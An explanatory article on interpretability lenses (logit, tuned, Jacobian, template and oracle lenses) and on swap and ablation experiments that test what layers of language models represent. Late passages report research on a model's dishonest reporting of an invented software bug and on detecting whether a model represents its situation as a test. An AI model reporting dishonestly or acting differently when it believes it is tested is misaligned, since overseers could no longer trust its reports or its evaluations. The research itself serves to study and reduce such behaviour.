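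A successful decomposition of a deep layer would identify which parts of the layer's weights a prediction needs, so it could avoid the invented routes of an end-to-end SAE and the misplaced steps of a cross-layer transcoder. It would still have to explain how those parts interact. If a block applies the function $\max(0, z)$ and two pieces contribute −1 and 3 to $z$, the result is 2. Alone, the first piece gives 0 and the second gives 3, so each piece's effect on the output depends on the other. Bushnaq and colleagues have only preliminary results on these interactions, and their graphs can't reproduce the model's output without running the model. Their four-layer network also lacks the long middle stretch of a large model, where dozens of layers can share one computation.

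## Can a layer be read from the words it makes the model likely to say?

Researchers can often turn a layer's state into a list of sensible words, but the list depends on how they map the state to the vocabulary. The logit lens treats a middle layer's state as if it were the final one, which fails when the two layers represent the same thing in different directions.

Suppose the residual stream has two numbers, and the unembedding takes the score for "spider" from the first and the score for "door" from the second. A middle layer represents a spider as (0, 3), and a later layer adds (3, −3), leaving (3, 0). The model predicts "spider", but the logit lens gives "door" at the middle layer. The loss doesn't penalise this mismatch because it depends only on the final scores.

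The logit lens should become more reliable towards the output, where few layers remain to change the state. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For a question with the answer "red" and the unstated intermediate step "Mars", the logit lens showed both words in the upper layers. Below 58% of the network's depth, it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

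### Correcting the coordinates with a fitted map

The tuned lens corrects the state at each layer with a map and an offset fitted to the model's final predictions:

$$\tilde h_\ell=(I+A_\ell)\,h_\ell+b_\ell .$$

In the example, a matrix $A_\ell$ with rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1) and no offset turns (0, 3) into (3, 0), so the lens gives "spider".

But a fitted map can also pick up information that the model doesn't use. Suppose the state after "New" contains only the identity of that token. The map can learn from its training text that "York" is a likely continuation, and the lens will then give "York" at a layer that has computed nothing about it. For a stream of 5,000 numbers, $A_\ell$ has 25 million adjustable entries, enough to store many such associations.

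Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the answer. On the Mars question, it gave "red" from 38% of the depth onwards and mostly hid the intermediate step. Before that depth, its advantage over the logit lens came entirely from the offset $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input. The common words that Gupta and colleagues saw at early layers may therefore have come from the offset.

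In other models, a fitted map can recover much more from the first layer. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) fitted such maps to eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 226 million tokens of text. In two 32-billion-parameter models, the map's top-ranked token at layer 1, from a vocabulary of about 100,000, matched the model's final choice about 20% of the time. The logit lens recovered almost nothing until the final phase.

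A fixed guess is unlikely to be right that often, so these maps must be using the input. Lombardo and colleagues conclude that predictive information is present from the first layer but hidden in overlapping directions. Much of that information could be word-pair statistics, which a map can learn from the identity of the current token. Fitting the same kind of map to the embeddings would show how much layer 1 adds.

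### Three phases in the fitted maps

Lombardo and colleagues then used the maps to compare layers. At each layer, they found the $k$ directions in the state that $A_\ell$ corrects most strongly, and measured how far the space they span turns from one layer to the next:

$$\mathrm{RSS}_\ell=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{r=1}^{k}\cos\theta_r ,$$

where the $\theta_r$ are the angles between the two spaces. Identical spaces score 1 and perpendicular ones 0. Two planes that share one line but are otherwise perpendicular score 0.5. With depth, the similarity rose, stayed nearly level and then fell, and the researchers divided the network accordingly:

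| Phase | Average share of layers | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Seeding | 20% | Adds candidates for the next token |
| Hoisting | 59% | Concentrates the prediction on fewer candidates |
| Focal convergence | 21% | Writes the winner in a form the unembedding can use |

During the first phase, the map went from ranking the final choice first in 20% of cases to doing so in 35%. Deeper models mainly had a longer middle phase. Ten extra layers lengthened it by about nine layers in Qwen2.5 and six in OLMo2, so Lombardo and colleagues infer that extra depth mostly goes into choosing among candidates. If a deep model were a stretched copy of a shallow one, as Csordás and colleagues suggest, all three phases would grow in proportion.

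The boundaries are less certain than they appear in the table. The procedure places one boundary in each half of the network, so it would divide even a smooth curve into three phases. The maps' accuracy rose continuously through all the phases. The measure also depends on the map's corrections, which shrink towards the output as the logit lens becomes accurate. These small corrections could change direction from layer to layer even if the information about the next token stayed in the same place. Part of the fall in similarity may therefore come from the shrinking corrections.

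### The Jacobian lens

To avoid relying on correlations, Gurnee and colleagues measured what a change in a layer's state does to the final state. Their Jacobian lens averages this effect over many texts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

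The vectors here are columns, so $W_U$ stands on the left. The derivative gives the effect of a small change at position $t$ on the final state at position $t'$, which can be the same position or any later one. The average covers 1,000 passages of 128 tokens from text similar to pretraining data. Setting $J_\ell=I$ gives the logit lens. Because the derivative includes effects on later positions, the lens can show a word that the model has pre-cached for later use.

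Each row of $W_UJ_\ell$ is a direction in the stream that belongs to one vocabulary token, called its lens vector. Averaging is meant to separate a general disposition to say a word from the use of a concept in one prompt. In an invented example, a small step along one direction changes three scores as follows:

| Context | "spider" | "8" | "web" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question about the animal's legs | 1 | 4 | 0 |
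| A question about what it builds | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| A story about to name the animal | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| A story that names it later | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the question about legs, the direction mostly raises the score for "8". Averaged over all contexts, it raises "spider" most, so the Jacobian lens would label it "spider". But averaging cancels opposite effects. A direction that raises a score by 3 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 3 in the other half would not show up in the lens, however much the model uses it.

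*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) computes a separate matrix for each input, which reproduces the model's final vector almost exactly. The method treats attention weights, rescaling factors and part of the feed-forward function as constants, so a matrix can reproduce an output without showing how that output would respond to a change in the input. For example, at $x=2$, the function $x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, equals $0.88\times2=1.76$. Holding $\sigma$ fixed at 0.88 gives the same value but implies a slope of 0.88. The true slope is 1.09, because $\sigma$ also changes with $x$.

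The Jacobian lens is only approximate for any one prompt, but it gives a fixed set of directions to test. Gurnee and colleagues compared it with the other two lenses on six kinds of prompt, each with a known intermediate step that appeared in neither the input nor the output. The Jacobian lens found the step most reliably on all six, even when its matrix was averaged over only ten passages, but it was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token at most layers. A lens can therefore predict the output well without showing how the model reaches it.

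### Which words appear at which depth?

Gurnee and colleagues found that in Sonnet 4.5, the lens produces mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. From about 38% to 92% of the way through, the words often name a topic, a task or an intermediate result, and in the last few layers they switch to the next token. In one test, the model had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. At a token in the middle of the sentence, the lens gave "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" at successively deeper layers, and finally the next token of the sentence.

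Several statistics change at about the same depths. The top word tends to stay the same from one position to the next in the middle layers, but not in the early or final layers. Agreement with the model's next token is close to zero in the early layers, rises slowly through the middle and jumps near the end.

All of these measurements use the lens, so the lens could be causing the noise in the early layers. A change at an early layer passes through many non-linear steps before reaching the output, so its average effect may be a poor guide to its effect on any particular text. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues propose giving the model inputs of graded strength and looking for a sudden switch in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues added a similar test after the first draft of that commentary.

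They replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, using 16 pairs of names and 40 sentences. Then, without using the lens, they measured where the model's state lay between its states for the two unmixed names. As the mixture changed, the state in the early layers moved gradually from one country to the other. In layers from about 38% of the depth onward, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. So something in the network does change at that depth, although early layers could still contain words that the lens can't read.

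These boundaries don't match those from the fitted maps, where the last phase takes up about a fifth of the network. The two studies used different models, but they also measured different things. At 85% of the depth, a fitted map could already predict the final token easily from a layer's state, while "Mars" could still be read from that state as a word the model might say.

### Serial steps in late layers

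The best evidence that the lens correctly shows the depth at which a computation happens comes from arithmetic. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 answers 49. At the final position, the lens ranked 21 first at around 71% of the depth, 42 at around 79%, and 49 only in the last layers.

Gurnee and colleagues checked this with a separate intervention. They calculated the model's average state when the first sum was 21 and when it was some other value, then added the difference at one layer at a time. Adding it changed the answer only at around 71% of the model's depth. The same intervention for the product changed the answer at around 79%, and for the final answer only in the last few layers.

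So on this problem, late layers compute new values from earlier results, which counts against the idea that they only refine an existing prediction. This can fit with the skipping experiments, which suggested that late layers work mainly for the current position, because the whole chain takes place at the position that produces the answer. The evidence comes from one form of arithmetic problem, so we can't tell how often late layers work this way on ordinary text.

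### Swapping one word for another

A word in the lens could accompany a computation without taking part in it. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues exchange two words inside the state. If the columns of $V$ are the lens vectors for the two words, and $V^\dagger$ is its pseudoinverse, then

$$c=V^\dagger h,\qquad h_{\text{new}}=h+V\big(\mathrm{swap}(c)-c\big).$$

Suppose the first coordinate of a state stands for "spider", the second for "ant" and the third for everything else. Swapping the first two coordinates turns (5, 1, 7) into (1, 5, 7).

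Sonnet 4.5 answers 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. After the swap from "spider" to "ant", it answers 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The lens vector for "spider" might contain a little of the vector for "8", and the swap could then work without any intermediate step. If so, swapping the intermediate word and swapping the answer should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier.

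They also found the intermediate concept's direction by averaging the model's states over prompts that imply the same concept. The part of this direction they could build from 25 lens vectors explained only 10% to 15% of its variance. Yet swapping that part changed the answer as expected on 61% of 90 prompts, while swapping the much larger remainder did so on only 28%. The rate for the remainder fell to 6% when they held the concept's lens coordinates at their original values. A small share of the state can therefore carry most of a concept's effect on the answer, much as a few directions of high curvature have most of the effect on one prediction.

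The swaps work better for some kinds of concepts than for others. In another experiment, the researchers made the same swap, for example from "France" to "China", in prompts about a country's capital, language or continent. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps gave the expected answer. Countries succeeded in 42 of 48 cases and number words in none. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised the total to 101. The model may handle small numbers outside the directions that the lens finds, or its directions for them may differ from those of the number tokens.

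### Computations that the lens misses

Some information affects the output without appearing in the lens. When a model continues a text with lines of fixed width, it has to track the length of the current line. Gurnee and colleagues found almost no number words in the lens during this task, although the model broke its lines at about the right place. When they asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping them changed the answer. The same swaps didn't affect the line breaks.

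A word can also appear in the lens when the task doesn't depend on it. While Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, the lens contained "Spanish". When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model changed its answer to questions about the language or a famous author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. The lens therefore showed a representation of the language, but not the one the model used to continue the text.

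To measure how much the model depends on these words, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens vectors at each position over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for the ten most likely next tokens, to avoid simply blocking the output. With the strongest version of this removal, accuracy on questions that require an intermediate step fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Performance hardly fell on multiple-choice exams, sentiment classification and finding answers in a text, but it did fall on translation, analogies and summaries. It fell less on maths problems when the model could write out its reasoning, presumably because it could then read intermediate results from the text.

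Removing the vectors changed the prediction much less at most positions in ordinary text than it did on those questions. The training loss averages over all positions, so a computation that matters at only a few of them has little effect on it. But the base model, which has had only pretraining, already has these representations, and they affect its output. Next-token prediction can therefore evidently produce them, even though most individual predictions depend on them very little.

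A few lens vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance in a state beyond what random directions explained. About 25 vectors were active at a time in the middle band, but Dehaene and colleagues point out that these may represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, since several words can describe one thing. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present anywhere in the band at once, and one or two at a single layer.

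The later layers seem to respond especially strongly to lens directions. In the middle band, the next feed-forward block amplified lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, but it amplified the output directions of individual neurons no more than random directions.

### Base and post-trained models

The lens can also show how training after pretraining changes what a layer represents. In one example, a user says they took 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous dose, and that the pain is gone. While the post-trained model was still reading this sentence, the lens gave "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". For the base model, it gave "pain", "now" and "feels". When the dose was changed to a standard 1,000 mg, the lens gave "safely", "safe" and "maximum" for the post-trained model.

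Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern in small sets of prompts about bereavement, danger and answers the model had to withhold. Both models gave similar replies, but the post-trained model represented parts of the reply earlier, during the user's message. It may do this because it no longer has to predict what the user will write next, which would free those positions to prepare the reply. The comparison can't isolate this cause, because post-training changes the training texts as well as the loss. The largest of these sets had ten prompts, and the researchers chose in advance which words to look for.

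They also tested more directly whether a loss on later text can shape earlier states. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through various tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it on reflections based on ethical principles. The loss covered only the reflections. In later tests, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in the lens while the model read the task, even though nobody asked it to reflect.

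Its score for dishonest reporting also fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on tasks where an agent had invented a software bug. Removing the lens vectors for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22 but didn't affect the original model. On a second test, removing such vectors reversed only part of the improvement. The states before a reflection received no direct signal in the split gradient, so the new content must have come from the pre-cached signal, from weights shared with the reflections, or both.

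### Longer phrases and other models

Each lens vector belongs to a single token, so "blackmail" appears only as the fragment "black". The lens also gives an unordered list, which can show "spider", "legs" and "eight" together but not how the model relates them. Some lists make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the cause is noise or content they don't recognise.

The "template lens" covers about 12,700 common words, including words of several tokens. For each word, it averages the model's states in passages where that word would come next, then adjusts for the general variation between states. It worked much better than the Jacobian lens on words of several tokens and about equally well on single tokens. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes skipped ahead to the answer, because both rely on correlations with the output.

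The swap and ablation results come from Anthropic's own models, whose weights outsiders can't inspect, so tests on open models are important. The researchers released their code, and in an invited commentary Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the findings on an open model. The software project *JLence* reimplements the method for Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Its Jacobians match the effects of actual small changes to the state to within 1% to 2%. This checks the calculation but doesn't test whether these models have the same layer bands. *J-Space*, an explanatory article on Hugging Face, works through a small example on another open model.

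### Descriptions written by a language model

A language model can describe a state in whole sentences. Patchscopes inserts the state into a new prompt and has the model itself describe it. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about a state. A natural-language autoencoder uses one model to describe the state and another to reconstruct the state from that description.

A fluent description may depend heavily on the model that writes it. A state almost surely identifies the whole prompt, so a capable describer could in principle recover the question and work out an answer that the original model never computed. Rebuilding the state from the text is a useful but insufficient check, because the two models in an autoencoder train together and could develop a private code. If the describer always wrote "the user is cheerful" for states with some unrelated property, the model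 that rebuilds the state could learn to restore that property, and the reconstruction would be good even though the description was false.

Gurnee and colleagues developed an "oracle lens". They first trained a model to turn phrases into directions and froze it, then trained a second model to propose phrases whose directions add up to the layer's state. After rescaling, the phrases explained only 31% of the variance, much less than an autoencoder can, but some were still informative. Just before the last line of a faulty program, one phrase was "TypeError: dictionary changed", the error the program would cause. The studied model's own continuations at that point contained only the next line of code.

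Researchers can also test a description by changing the state or the prompt and checking that the description changes to match. An earlier study used an autoencoder to detect whether a model represented its situation as a test. To validate the descriptions, the researchers pushed the model's states towards "test" or "ordinary conversation", and rewrote artificial prompts to look more realistic. Gurnee and colleagues repeated both checks with a score based on two words in the Jacobian lens. Pushing the states moved the score in the expected direction on all six sets of prompts. Making the prompts more realistic lowered it on all eleven sets, significantly on eight. The two methods also tended to agree on individual positions. When a position the autoencoder had flagged was compared with one it hadn't, the flagged position had the higher lens score about 85% of the time.

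In another comparison, an automated investigator used each method to judge 18 claims about what a model had represented in six transcripts. The Jacobian lens did about as well as the autoencoder on four transcripts and worse on two. But the correct answers came from an earlier analysis that used the autoencoder, so the comparison favoured the autoencoder.

In one case where the two methods disagreed, a user wrote in English and the model replied in Russian. According to the autoencoder's description, the model represented the user as Russian even before the message mentioned vodka. The Jacobian lens showed no words related to Russia at those positions. The lens may have missed the representation, or the autoencoder's description may be false. A better test than generating another description would be to find a candidate direction for "Russian" at those early positions, remove it, and check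 whether the model still replies in Russian.
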